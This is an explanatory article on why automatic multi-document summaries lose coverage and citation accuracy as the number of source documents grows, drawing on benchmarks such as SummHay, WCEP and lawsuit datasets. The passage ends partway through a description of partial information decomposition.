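# Why summaries get worse as the number of source documents grows

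## What is multi-document summarisation, and how are summaries scored?

Multi-document summarisation is the task of writing one summary of several documents about the same event or subject. A news editor does this when merging the day's reports on an earthquake, as does a doctor when pooling the results of forty trials of one drug. Researchers have been trying to automate the task since at least the 1990s. Today they usually use a large language model, a program that learns to write by training on a large amount of text.

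Multi-document summarisation turns a set of documents, called a cluster, into a single concise text. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-document Summarization via Deep Learning Techniques*, write the cluster as a set D of documents d₁ to d_N. Extractive systems copy sentences from the documents, while abstractive systems, which include most of those that use language models, write new ones. N can range from two to several hundred. Summaries tend to get worse as N rises, though how much worse depends a good deal on what the scorer counts.

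Much of the research concerns news. Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal*, wrote with three uses in mind: search results pages, timelines of running events, and news feeds that group stories. The equivalent in medicine is the systematic review, which gathers every relevant study of a treatment and states what they jointly show. DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *MS2*, report that one review takes a year or two. They collected 20,000 reviews covering 470,000 studies. The average review drew on 23 studies and the largest on 401.

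Lawyers face longer documents. *Multi-LexSum* (2022) collects 9,280 expert summaries of American civil rights lawsuits, where the papers in a single case often run past two hundred pages. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) reports that an expert needs one to four hours to write one such summary. The newest use is in research tools that search the literature and write a review with citations. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), researchers used to judge these tools mainly on whether they found the right papers, but now they also check whether the review is accurate and leaves nothing important out.

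Summarising a single document is easier than summarising a cluster, partly because there is less to read, but also because one author has already put the material in order, settled on one set of figures and, ideally, made each point once. In a news article, the main facts are usually near the top. A cluster has none of these advantages. Ma and colleagues write that methods built for single documents are bad at handling redundancy (the same fact in more than one document), contradiction and the relations between documents. Contradictions are fairly common. DeYoung and colleagues used a classifier to label whether each study and each review found that a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference. Only 53.8% of the study labels matched the label of the review.

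### A small cluster: the 2023 Hebei floods

*EventSum* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) prints a cluster small enough to check by eye, made up of extracts from five Chinese news reports on the summer 2023 floods in Hebei province.

| Report | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | From 27 July, heavy rain over most of Hebei, due to Typhoon Doksuri and the meeting of cold and warm air masses |
| 2 | By noon on 1 August, 9 people dead and 6 missing as a result of the rain |
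| 3 | By 10 August, 29 people dead, including 6 who had earlier been missing |
| 4 | On 11 August, the provincial government puts the number of affected counties at 110 |
| 5 | By 30 June, all 2,895 post-disaster transport projects complete |

The accompanying summary includes the rain and its cause, the 29 deaths, the 110 counties and the finished transport projects. It leaves out the nine deaths and the six missing people.

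Even here the writer has to make several decisions. The six missing people are the repeated fact. They appear in two reports, first as missing and then, it seems, among the dead, so a careless merge would give 29 dead and six still missing. The death toll is an updated figure. It was nine on 1 August and 29 on 10 August, so the later number replaces the earlier one, and adding them to get 38 would be wrong.

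The extract on reconstruction gives a day and a month but no year, so the repairs appear to come almost four weeks before the rain. The summary dates them to July 2024, which the writer must have worked out from something outside the extract, such as the article's publication date.

According to report 1, the typhoon and the air masses brought the rain, and according to report 2, the rain killed people, but no single extract connects the typhoon to the deaths. A statement that links two events, for example that one caused or preceded the other, is a relational fact. In a cluster, its two halves may lie in different documents.

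### Tokens, context windows and what the model receives

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is typically one token, and a rare word is split into several. In English, 750 words are roughly 1,000 tokens. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once.

Around 2019, leading models had context windows of 512 or 1,024 tokens, about one news article (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, *Summary of a Haystack*, 2024). By 2025, Google and OpenAI both offered models with windows of a million tokens. A model counts as long-context if its window is about 100,000 tokens or more, and 100 documents of ordinary news length just about fit in 100,000 tokens.

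The two basic ways to feed a cluster to such a model are full context, which gives it every document at once, and retrieval, which gives it only the most relevant ones. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, compared the two, along with methods that condense the documents in stages. For retrieval, they ranked the documents by relevance to the user's question, kept the best ones up to 32,000 tokens and gave them to the model in their original order. When a collection had no question, they ranked the documents against the phrase "Generate a summary of the document", which must have been little help in identifying the relevant ones.

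Some of the information missing from "full-context" summaries was never given to the model, because the documents were shortened to fit the input limit. In one of Pratapa and Mitamura's collections, the average cluster has 186 articles of about 1,000 words each, or some 190,000 words in all. They had capped the input at 128,000 tokens, so they shortened the longest articles until the cluster fitted. Dou and colleagues, who worked with lawsuits, trimmed the end of every document in proportion to its length.

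### Scoring by overlap with a reference

Most scoring starts from a reference summary, usually the work of a person, and measures how close the model's summary comes to it. The oldest measure still in wide use is ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n words, and ROUGE-N in its recall form is

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

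ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of the summary's own n-grams that match).

To see what this can miss, suppose the reference is "The bridge collapsed because floodwater had washed away its foundations", which has ten words and nine word pairs.

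| Candidate summary | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge collapsed and floodwater had washed away its foundations. | 9/10 | 7/9 | lost |
| Floodwater had washed away its foundations because the bridge collapsed. | 10/10 | 7/9 | reversed |
| Floodwater erosion caused the bridge to fail. | 3/10 | 1/9 | kept |

Replacing "because" with "and" loses one matching word in ten. A reader might still guess the connection, but the sentence no longer states it. Reversing cause and effect does not lower the single-word score. The only candidate that gives the correct explanation in different words scores far below the others.

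BERTScore was an attempt to do better on both paraphrase and word order. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that n-gram scores punish honest rewording and barely punish a swap of cause and effect. Their method runs both texts through a language model that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. It then pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the summary and averages the similarities. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For a reference of n tokens with vectors r₁ to r_n, and a summary whose tokens have vectors s₁, s₂ and so on, the recall is

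$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, s_j)$$

Precision is calculated the same way, starting from the summary's words. "Fail" can now get credit for matching "collapsed". The vectors also carry some information about the surrounding words, so a reversed sentence should score somewhat lower. But the score is still an average over tokens, and nine of the ten words in the bridge sentence stay the same when the causal link is removed. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, which if anything makes a common word like "because" count for less.

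Both measures are still used. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports both, and they take little compute and allow new results to be compared with old ones. Zhu and colleagues consider both inadequate for judging whether a summary of an unfolding event is complete, and the bridge example suggests they are right about that.

### Scoring by facts, support and sources

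The alternative is to break the reference into separate facts and check the summary for each one. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the required facts that the summary includes. Laban and colleagues give an example with three facts to cover about students coping with exam stress. The summary explains a timed study technique in full (100 points), mentions a meditation app but not that the student uses it for 15 minutes each morning (50), and omits the breathing exercises before bed (0), so its coverage is the average, 50.

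Laban and colleagues also score citations, which they can do because they had a language model write the documents to specification and so know exactly which ones contain each fact. The study technique appears in five documents. The summary cites two documents for it, one of them correct, so its citation precision is 50%, its recall 20% and its F1 29. For the meditation app, it cites five documents, including four of the six that contain the fact, so the F1 is 73. Multiplying coverage by citation quality for each fact and averaging over all three gives a joint score of just under 22, far below the summary's coverage score of about 50.

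Dou and colleagues instead use a fixed list of 26 items that a summary of a lawsuit should contain where they apply, such as the filing date and the remedies sought. They found that 78% of expert summaries also contained facts outside the list, nearly seven on average, so they score those separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models they tested, reached a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3 on the list. They conclude that models omit facts more often than they invent them. The gap between the two scores suggests the same, but precision here measures agreement with the expert's summary, so a true detail that the expert left out counts against the model just as an invented one does.

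Invented claims reduce a summary's faithfulness, which is the degree to which the documents support what it says. An entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, can measure faithfulness by testing whether each claim in the summary follows from the documents. It can also measure coverage by testing whether each expected fact follows from the summary. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage this way, with separate counts for events, their details, causes and order in time.

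A summary can do well on faithfulness and badly on coverage, or the reverse, and neither measure guarantees that it is correct. The 1 August report fully supports the sentence "Nine people died in the Hebei floods", but that count is twenty too low. A checker that looks only for some supporting passage will accept the sentence anyway.

Research tools need a further check, because a citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests each claim again against its cited source, and notes that small specialised classifiers do this about as well as large models at a fraction of the cost. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) averages four scores: coverage of necessary points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall. It includes relevance because an early look at the output showed that research tools strayed off topic more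 often than they invented facts.

Scoring summaries fact by fact looks much more dependable than earlier automatic methods, at least when the expected facts are known in advance. Laban and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best automatic measure of coverage had a correlation of only 0.37 with human judgement. On their own task, where the expected facts are known, human annotators agreed with one another at 0.77. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, reached 0.72 as a judge and cost about $7 for 200 summaries, compared with $325 for human annotators.

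### How many documents is "many"?

Researchers have used "multi-document" for clusters of very different sizes. The table gives averages. Those for WCEP (the Wikipedia Current Events Portal collection), SummHay (the collection from *Summary of a Haystack*) and Background are for the versions that Pratapa and Mitamura used in their large-scale tests.

| Collection | Subject | Documents per cluster | Length of reference summary |
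|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | News | 2.7 | 264 words |
| DUC 2003–04 and TAC 2011 | News | about 10 | 100–110 words |
| EventSum | News events, in Chinese | 11.4 | 161 characters |
| WCEP | News events | 76 | 34 words |
| SummHay | Invented conversations and news | 100 | 185 words |
| Background | Earlier stages of a news story | 186 | 174 words |

Cluster sizes vary a lot around their averages. In *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019), more than half of the training clusters contain just two articles, and only 33 of nearly 45,000 contain ten. The full WCEP dataset averages 235 articles per cluster, but the median is 78 and the largest cluster has 8,411. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues capped clusters at 100 articles for their experiments because some of the methods they tested could not handle more.

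The datasets also differ in who wrote and chose their documents. Professional editors picked the Multi-News articles for each story. A classifier picked most of the WCEP articles. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues checked 350 of its choices by hand and found that 18% had nothing to do with the event. Documents that the task does not need, like these, are called distractors. In SummHay, a language model wrote every document, with each fact planted in at least five of them. A gap between scores on Multi-News and SummHay therefore reflects these differences as well as the number of documents.

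## Does quality fall as documents are added, and which part of it?

Summary quality falls as documents are added, and most of the loss is in coverage. A model given more documents usually includes a smaller share of the facts its summary should contain. The share of the summary that is wrong or irrelevant changes much less. When the model must also cite its sources, citation quality falls more than coverage.

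A useful test changes only the number of documents the model gets and keeps the document type, the question and the scorer the same.

### From two documents to ten

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, ran a test close to this ideal. They used the SummHay documents, which come with lists of the facts planted in each one, and put them into groups of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, with 500 groups of each size. The documents in a group share a topic and are either all news articles or all conversations. They average about 750 words, so even a group of ten is only about 10,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of every model tested.

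The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 (70B) and Qwen 2 (72B). Each received a subtopic, such as how the students in a conversation manage stress, and had to list what the documents contained about it in any number of short bullet points. A cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, then compared the list with the expected facts. The hallucination rate is the share of bullet points that match no expected fact.

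Recall clearly dropped as the groups grew from two documents to ten. The hallucination rate mostly changed by 5 points or less, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash got noticeably worse, by up to 10 points. In a variant that asked only for facts shared between documents, recall fell by up to 33%, with the largest drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A larger group of documents contains more facts about the subtopic, but the lists did not lengthen to match, and recall dropped. The additional facts may also make the hallucination rate look steadier than it is, because a vague bullet point has more expected facts to match with ten documents than with two.

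Though steady, the hallucination rate was not low. It ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the size of the group. Most of what this study counts as hallucination is not invention, so a rate of 75% does not mean that three quarters of a summary was made up.

### What counted as a hallucination

To find out what the unmatched bullet points contained, Belem and colleagues read more than 700 of them and sorted the errors into four types. The shares below are for news summaries of two documents, and they add up to more than 100% because one bullet point can contain more than one type of error.

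| Type of error | What it means | Share of a model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedantic | True but uninformative: restates the subtopic, opens or closes the list with a general remark, or is far too broad or too detailed | 52–79% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Off the subtopic, or repeats another point | 23–87% |
| Context inconsistency | Distorts the source, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim | 11–36% |
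| Fabrication | Contradicts the documents or has no support in them | 0–9% |

Under this definition, a closing remark such as "Overall, students have many ways of coping with stress" is a hallucination. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash often added one or two such remarks. Some correct points also count as errors, usually because the model merged two facts into one bullet and the judge could not match the bullet to either.

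So the models were much more faithful to the documents than a rate of 75% suggests, at least with two documents. The annotators did not check larger groups by hand because reading that much text closely is hard work. Invention could therefore account for a larger share of the errors at ten documents than at two, and the overall rate would not show it.

The conversation figures also depend heavily on the decision by Belem and colleagues to count partial matches as correct. The judge rated whether a bullet point covered a fact fully, partly or not at all. It made each comparison in both directions and kept the worse rating, so a point that covered a fact but added unsupported detail got a lower rating. Counting partial matches as wrong would have changed the news results by less than 5% but the conversation results by about 30%, so the news results are the safer guide to how high the rate is.

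### When the documents contain nothing relevant

In the main test, the documents always contained something for the models to find. Belem and colleagues also paired 250 groups of documents with a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. They told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases.

The models often wrote a summary even when there was nothing to summarize. GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the correct reply only 21% of the time on conversations. Llama 3.1 did best, at 71% on news.

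The rate of correct refusals fell sharply as the groups of documents grew, especially for conversations, although Llama 3.1's rate fell by less than 8 points. This is probably because a larger group contains more passages that are related to the subtopic but don't address it, and the model summarises those instead.

This is an exception to the finding that errors stay flat. Suppose someone asks what guests thought of a hotel's location, and no review mentions it. The more reviews the model is given, the more likely it is to produce a list of opinions about the location anyway. The reader can't easily notice the error without reading the reviews, which the summary was meant to avoid.

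### Relevant documents against all hundred

Ten documents is still a small cluster. The full SummHay collections have a hundred documents each.

Laban and colleagues built each collection from a topic, such as three students discussing an exam. A language model proposed about nine subtopics and then roughly seven facts for each. Every fact had to be independent of the others and specific, usually with a number, a date or a name. For each document, they drew a random set of facts and had the model write about 750 words that included all of them. Further checks confirmed that the facts had ended up in the right documents. This produced ten collections of 100 documents, with an average of 93,000 tokens per collection and 92 questions in total.

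Each question covers one subtopic, and the model must answer in bullet points with citations. The models were told how many points to write, unlike those in the smaller test, so short lists cannot explain the facts they missed. As in the exam-stress example, each answer gets a coverage score, a citation score and a joint score that combines the two.

Laban and colleagues asked the models each question twice, once with all 100 documents and once with only those containing the most facts about the subtopic, up to 15,000 tokens (about 15 documents). The table shows results for six of the nine models tested both ways, and the average for all nine.

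| Model | Coverage: relevant → all | Citation: relevant → all | Joint: relevant → all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.4 → 76.2 | 50.7 → 22.3 | 42.5 → 18.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.7 → 73.6 | 51.7 → 23.5 | 41.2 → 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 → 66.1 | 54.6 → 16.2 | 43.4 → 11.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.1 → 57.9 | 41.4 → 5.5 | 28.9 → 3.2 |
| Command R+ | 61.0 → 44.5 | 60.2 → 19.9 | 38.3 → 9.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 → 70.0 | 64.1 → 51.0 | 44.6 → 37.8 |
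| Average of nine | 69.9 → 62.3 | 51.5 → 24.0 | 37.2 → 16.1 |

On average, coverage dropped by about 8 points, and the citation score fell by more than half. Claude 3 Opus still found most of the facts among 100 documents but was much worse at identifying where they came from. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, as its coverage rose slightly and its citation score fell by only 13 points.

The design of the collection explains some of the difference. Every fact is planted in at least five documents, so a model has several chances to find it and needs to find it only once to cover it. A full citation score requires citing every document that contains the fact and no others. There are fewer wrong documents to cite when the input holds only relevant ones.

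If anything, the comparison understates the damage to citations. The 15,000-token limit excluded some relevant documents, so even perfect citations would have scored only about 84. With all 100 documents in the input, a perfect score was possible, yet the models did far worse.

A smaller input can also lower coverage if it leaves out relevant documents. When Laban and colleagues supplied 15,000 tokens of documents picked at random, Claude 3 Opus covered only 56.5% of the expected facts, about 20 points below its score with all the documents. Distractors lowered its coverage by about 5 points, a quarter as much as missing documents did. The order of the documents, which was arbitrary here, also affects the joint score.

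As a human baseline, two annotators wrote a total of ten summaries in two-hour sessions. They averaged 74.5 for coverage, 73.9 for citation and 56.1 for the two jointly. Three of the models beat them on coverage when given the relevant documents, but no model scored above 64.1 on citation.

Ten summaries is a very small sample, and Laban and colleagues expected that the annotators would have improved with more time and instructions to check their work. More importantly, the annotators saw only the relevant documents, because reading 100 for each question was impractical. Their 56.1 can therefore be fairly compared with the models' 37.2, but not with the models' 16.1. There is no figure for how much worse a person's summary would be with all 100 documents.

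### Studies that found no fall

Some older work found that the number of documents made no difference. *MeanSum* (Chu and Liu, 2019) summarised customer reviews of businesses on Yelp. Its model turned each review into a vector, averaged the vectors and generated a new review from the average as the summary. It learned without example summaries, by rebuilding each review from its vector and keeping the summary's vector close to those of the reviews.

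Chu and Liu trained versions of the model on 4, 8 and 16 reviews at a time. The ROUGE-1 scores were 27.3, 28.9 and 28.3, which is essentially flat. They concluded that the model was fairly robust to the number of reviews.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The experiment varied the number of reviews during training. The reference summaries came from crowd workers who had each read eight reviews, so there was no reference for a summary of sixteen reviews and no way to tell whether such a summary left out more. The reviews were also short, at 150 tokens or fewer.

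ROUGE was also poorly suited to detecting a drop in quality. As a baseline, Chu and Liu took the single review that overlapped most with the others and used it unchanged as the summary. It scored 28.0, against 28.9 for their model. If one review scores nearly as high as a summary of all eight, ROUGE could hardly detect that a summary had missed the details of a few reviews. An average of vectors would in any case tend to keep what the reviews have in common, such as friendly staff, and lose the particulars, whether there are four reviews or sixteen.

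Parvandeh, Lahiri and Boroumand (2016), in *PerSum*, ran four extractive systems on Persian newspaper articles about 50 topics. Each system picked ten sentences per topic, and three native speakers rated the results from 1 to 7. The correlation between the number of articles on a topic and its average rating was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the researchers had expected topics with more articles to be harder to summarise.

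But the judges never saw the articles, because there were too many to read. They had only the title and a short description of each topic, and rated whether the summary was relevant to those and well presented. Ten relevant sentences can score well on that test however much they leave out, and a larger set of articles gives the system more relevant sentences to pick from. The judges could not rate coverage, which is the quality that fell in the later studies.

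The ratings were also noisy. The correlations between pairs of judges were 0.35, 0.14 and 0.12, and the lowest could easily be chance. With 50 topics, a correlation has to be about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate effect of document count could have gone undetected.

ROUGE can even rise as documents are added. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* reports scores by number of source documents on two collections. On Multi-News, scores fell as the number rose. On Multi-XScience, the task is to write the related-work passage of a scientific paper from the abstracts of the papers it cites. There, the researchers' models, trained to follow the documents' topics, improved steadily with more abstracts, but the base model without that training did not. This may be because each extra abstract supplies terms that the reference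 passage also uses, and the trained models were better at picking them up.

The same experiments show how training data can make document count appear to affect summary quality. A model trained directly on example summaries performed best on two-document Multi-News clusters, but its results became erratic and worse on larger clusters. Most of its training clusters had two documents, the most common size in Multi-News.

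### Where newer models stand

The five models in the small-group test and the nine in the SummHay comparison all date from 2024 or earlier. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reran the SummHay task on later models with about 20 documents per question. The paper mainly studied what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit, but it also tested the ordinary case in which the model receives everything at once. It averaged ten attempts at each question.

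| Model | Joint score, about 20 documents |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 |
| o3 | 30.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.6 |

The newer models are only slightly ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4o, which is about a year older, by 7 points. But the table can't be used to measure progress since the original test. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37.8 with 100 documents in 2024, and it seems unlikely that its successor is worse with a fifth as many, so something else about the set-up must differ. For the two models included in both tests, scores fell as documents were added, as expected. GPT-4o scored 43.4 with only the relevant documents, 23.9 with about 20 and 11.4 with all 100, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 26.8, 11.6 and 9.2.

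For larger inputs, the best recent evidence is from lawsuits. Dou and colleagues chose 100 cases, most of them filed in 2025, and sorted them into five bands of 20 by total document length, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Three of the models have context windows of a million tokens, enough for even the longest cases in full. These are their scores on the 26-item list for the shortest and longest bands.

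| Model | Precision: 32,000 → 512,000 tokens | Recall: 32,000 → 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4 → 68.1 | 63.6 → 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9 → 59.9 | 64.6 → 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 → 62.0 | 57.5 → 39.8 |

Recall fell in all 12 models that Dou and colleagues tested, while precision held steady or improved. The same pattern appeared between two documents and ten, but these inputs were up to fifty times as long. On the shortest cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as likely to include something the expert had left out as to miss something the expert had included. On the longest, it missed more than half of what the expert had included.

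GPT-5's results show why recall and precision need to be considered separately. Its recall fell from 62.6 on short cases to 50.7 on long ones, but its precision rose from 46.8 to 63.1, so its F1 rose from 52.6 to 55.4. Judged by F1 alone, GPT-5 would appear to summarise long cases better than short ones.

The lawsuits are weaker evidence about document count than the smaller tests. Dou and colleagues measured total length, and a case can be long because it has many documents or a few very long ones. Each length band also contains different lawsuits, so the long cases may be harder for other reasons. Experts wrote much longer summaries for the long cases, but the models did not.

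A comparison with human writers makes it less likely that the material alone explains the drop in quality. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) divides a set of scientific papers into thirds by length and compares human summaries with the average for several models. People led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, the models were very slightly ahead on the shortest papers but behind on the longest. Because people and models summarised the same papers, the widening gap suggests that longer sources create difficulties for models that they do not create for people. However, each summary covered a single paper, so the study tests the effect of length but not of the number of documents.

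The human lead on faithfulness also grew, from 0.26 to 0.57, which seems to conflict with the steady precision on the lawsuits and the steady hallucination rate on small groups. But those two scores compare the model's summary with a list of expected facts, and neither checks each statement against the documents. A summary could keep the same share of matching points while its details became less faithful to the source, particularly if the scorer gives credit for partial matches. Coverage falls in every one of these newer tests that measures it, but it is less certain that faithfulness holds steady.

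## How much loss follows from keeping the summary short?

If the source documents contain 50 distinct facts and the summary has room for only 20, it must omit at least 30, however good the model is. The size of this loss of coverage depends on how quickly additional documents add distinct facts, and on whether a minor fact counts as much as a central one.

### The ceiling for a summary of fixed length

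Suppose fact i has a probability p_i of appearing in any one document, independently of the others. The chance that all n documents leave it out is (1 − p_i)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct facts in the cluster is

$$U(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

A summary with room for B facts can cover at most about a fraction B/U(n) of the U(n) facts in the sources, or all of them if U(n) is smaller than B.

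In a hypothetical example, a story has 10 central facts, each appearing in 80% of the documents, and 100 minor facts, each appearing in 5%. The summary has room for 20 facts.

| Documents | Central facts present | Minor facts present | U(n) | Most facts a summary can cover | Share of mentions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 22.6 | 33 | 61% | 79% |
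| 10 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 50 | 40% | 71% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 92.3 | 102 | 20% | 66% |

Nearly all the growth in facts comes from minor ones, because two documents already contain almost every central fact. The growth also slows, from an average of three new facts with the eleventh document to less than half of one with the fifty-first.

The last column weights each fact by the number of documents that mention it. An average document mentions 8 central facts and 5 minor ones. A summary with all 10 central facts and any 10 of the minor ones covers about 8.5 of those 13 mentions, or 65%, however large the cluster gets. For 50 documents, that summary omits four fifths of the facts when all facts count equally, but about a third of the content when they are weighted. The weighted figure is more useful for a reader who wants the main points of a news story, while a doctor looking for a side effect that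 only one trial in forty reported needs the unweighted one.

Scoring against a short reference summary hides most of this loss, because the reference leaves out as many facts as the summary being scored. But it also gives good summaries lower scores as the number of documents grows, because writers choose different minor facts. Suppose two careful writers each include the 10 central facts and pick 10 minor ones at random. With 10 documents, they will agree on about 12.5 of their 20 facts, so if one summary is the reference, the other scores 62% for coverage. With 50 documents, they will agree on about 11, and the score falls to 55%, although both summaries are equally good.

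Arda and Yener prove a more general limit in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025). They adapt a theory of data compression in which the rate is the length of the compressed version and the distortion is the error it introduces. For a summary, the rate R is its length as a fraction of the text, and the distortion is any chosen measure of how much the summary differs from the text. If every summary is the same fraction R of its text, and the average distortion is at most D, then R cannot be lower than

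$$R_S(D) = \min \frac{I(S;T \mid \ell(T))}{\bar{L}}$$

where the minimum is over all summarisers that meet the distortion limit. I(S;T | ℓ(T)) is the mutual information between summary and text, meaning how much one reveals about the other once the text's length is known, and L̄ is the average length of a text.

Arda and Yener's toy example has four equally likely texts of four symbols each, and a fixed list of permitted summaries one to three symbols long. The lowest possible average distortion is zero with three symbols allowed, 0.25 with two, and 0.75 with one, so the second cut adds twice as much distortion as the first. The bound is looser than this, since it would allow zero distortion with two symbols. But they prove that the bound is also convex in general, which suggests that each further cut in length tends to add more distortion than the last.

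For real news articles, they had to approximate the bound, since nobody can list every possible article and summary. Their work also concerns single texts, although a cluster joined end to end can be treated as one. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) proposes a more practical version, in which one varies the summary's length and plots the share of questions about the text that it leaves unanswered. Plotting these curves for a model and a careful person, on clusters of increasing size, would be a good way to separate the loss due to length from the loss due to the model.

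### Do distinct facts accumulate this way?

Belem and colleagues counted the distinct planted facts in each of their groups of documents. These are the averages.

| Documents in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, all facts | 11.4 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 | 34.5 |
| News, facts on the subtopic | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Conversations, all facts | 5.2 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 21.7 |
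| Conversations, facts on the subtopic | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Five times as many documents contain about three times as many facts in news and four times as many in conversations. Even a crude version of U(n) that gives every fact the same probability comes fairly close to the actual counts. Matching it to the news groups of two and ten documents gives 45 facts with a 14% chance each. It then predicts 16.0, 19.9 and 23.3 facts for three, four and five documents, about 8% too many. The same fit for conversations predicts about 10% too few.

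This is a lenient test, because Laban and colleagues drew the facts for each document at random when they built the collection. Reporters copy one another and work from the same press releases. Fifty articles based on two agency reports might add little to them, in which case U(n) would overstate the loss.

The models only had to list facts on the subtopic, and in news the number of those facts grows more slowly than the total. If a model never wrote more points than two documents require, its coverage of ten documents would be at most 57% for news and 34% for conversations.

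### What human summaries take from each document

The example also assumes that a writer short of space puts the central facts first. *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?* (Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues, 2022) looked at nine Multi-News topics with four documents each. Annotators had matched the statements in each reference summary to statements in the documents. A single document covered 70% of the summary's statements, and two covered 95%.

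A summary containing only the example's central facts would give similar figures, since one document would contain 80% of them and two together would contain 96%. But these were the best documents for each topic, and nine topics is a small sample. One long, thorough article and three short ones would produce the same result even if no fact appeared twice. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes all documents are equally likely to contain a given fact.

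To study whole datasets, Wolhandler and colleagues automated the matching. Their program picks the document that covers the most of the summary, then adds the one that covers the most of what is left, and so on. The dispersion score is the sum of the percentages still uncovered after each step, divided by ten. If 30% is uncovered after one document, 5% after two and nothing after three, the score is 3.5.

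| Collection | Documents per cluster | Summary length in tokens | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP, ten-document version | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Multi-News | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC 2008–11 | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2003–04 | 10 | 102 | 6.6 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
| DUC 2005 | 30 | 250 | 13.4 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

The most useful comparison is between the two DUC collections with ten documents per cluster. The summaries in one are more than twice as long as those in the other, and its score is 10.2, compared with 6.6. This is consistent with writers starting with the widely reported facts and adding minor ones when they have space.

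In WCEP, a single article nearly always covers the whole reference summary, so a model could ignore the other nine and lose almost nothing. Wolhandler and colleagues tested something similar by training a summarisation model called PRIMERA on only the best document in each cluster. On Multi-News, it reached a ROUGE-2 score of 19.5, against 19.4 with every document. On DUC, where the references draw on more documents, the score was 7.0 with only the best document, against 8.7 with every document. They used the reference summary to pick the best document, which a real user could not do, so the result is more about the references than about how to build a summariser. With references like WCEP's, a model's score need not fall as documents are added, even though its summary leaves out more and more of their content.

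The dispersion scores also suggest that some loss is avoidable. On DUC 2004, the human references scored 7.2 and five automatic systems scored between 2.5 and 4.7. On TAC 2011, the references scored 4.6 and the systems scored between 1.9 and 3.9. The human writers seem to have drawn on more of the documents than the systems did. But the gaps are smaller than the variation between topics, and all five systems are older than today's language models.

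### Splitting a summary's information by source

*Which Information Matters?* (Mascarell, L'Homme and El Helou, 2024) tests how each document's contribution changes as the number of documents grows. Its method, partial information decomposition, divides what several sources reveal about a target into parts. In the paper's example, one source says that kimchi is fermented cabbage, and another says that fermented foods are rich in probiotics. The summary says that fermented foods such as kimchi are rich in probiotics.

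Both sources mention fermentation, so that information is redundant. Each also supplies unique information, one about kimchi and the other about fermented foods in general. Synergy is the information a reader gets only by combining the two, in this case that kimchi is a fermented food. The union is all the information that at least one source provides by itself.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Pair each summary sentence with each source sentence. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, estimates how much more probable the two sentences are together than they would be if they were unrelated.
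2. Average the logarithms of these ratios, with more weight on the more probable pairs. This gives the information that a document, or any set of sentences, provides about the summary.
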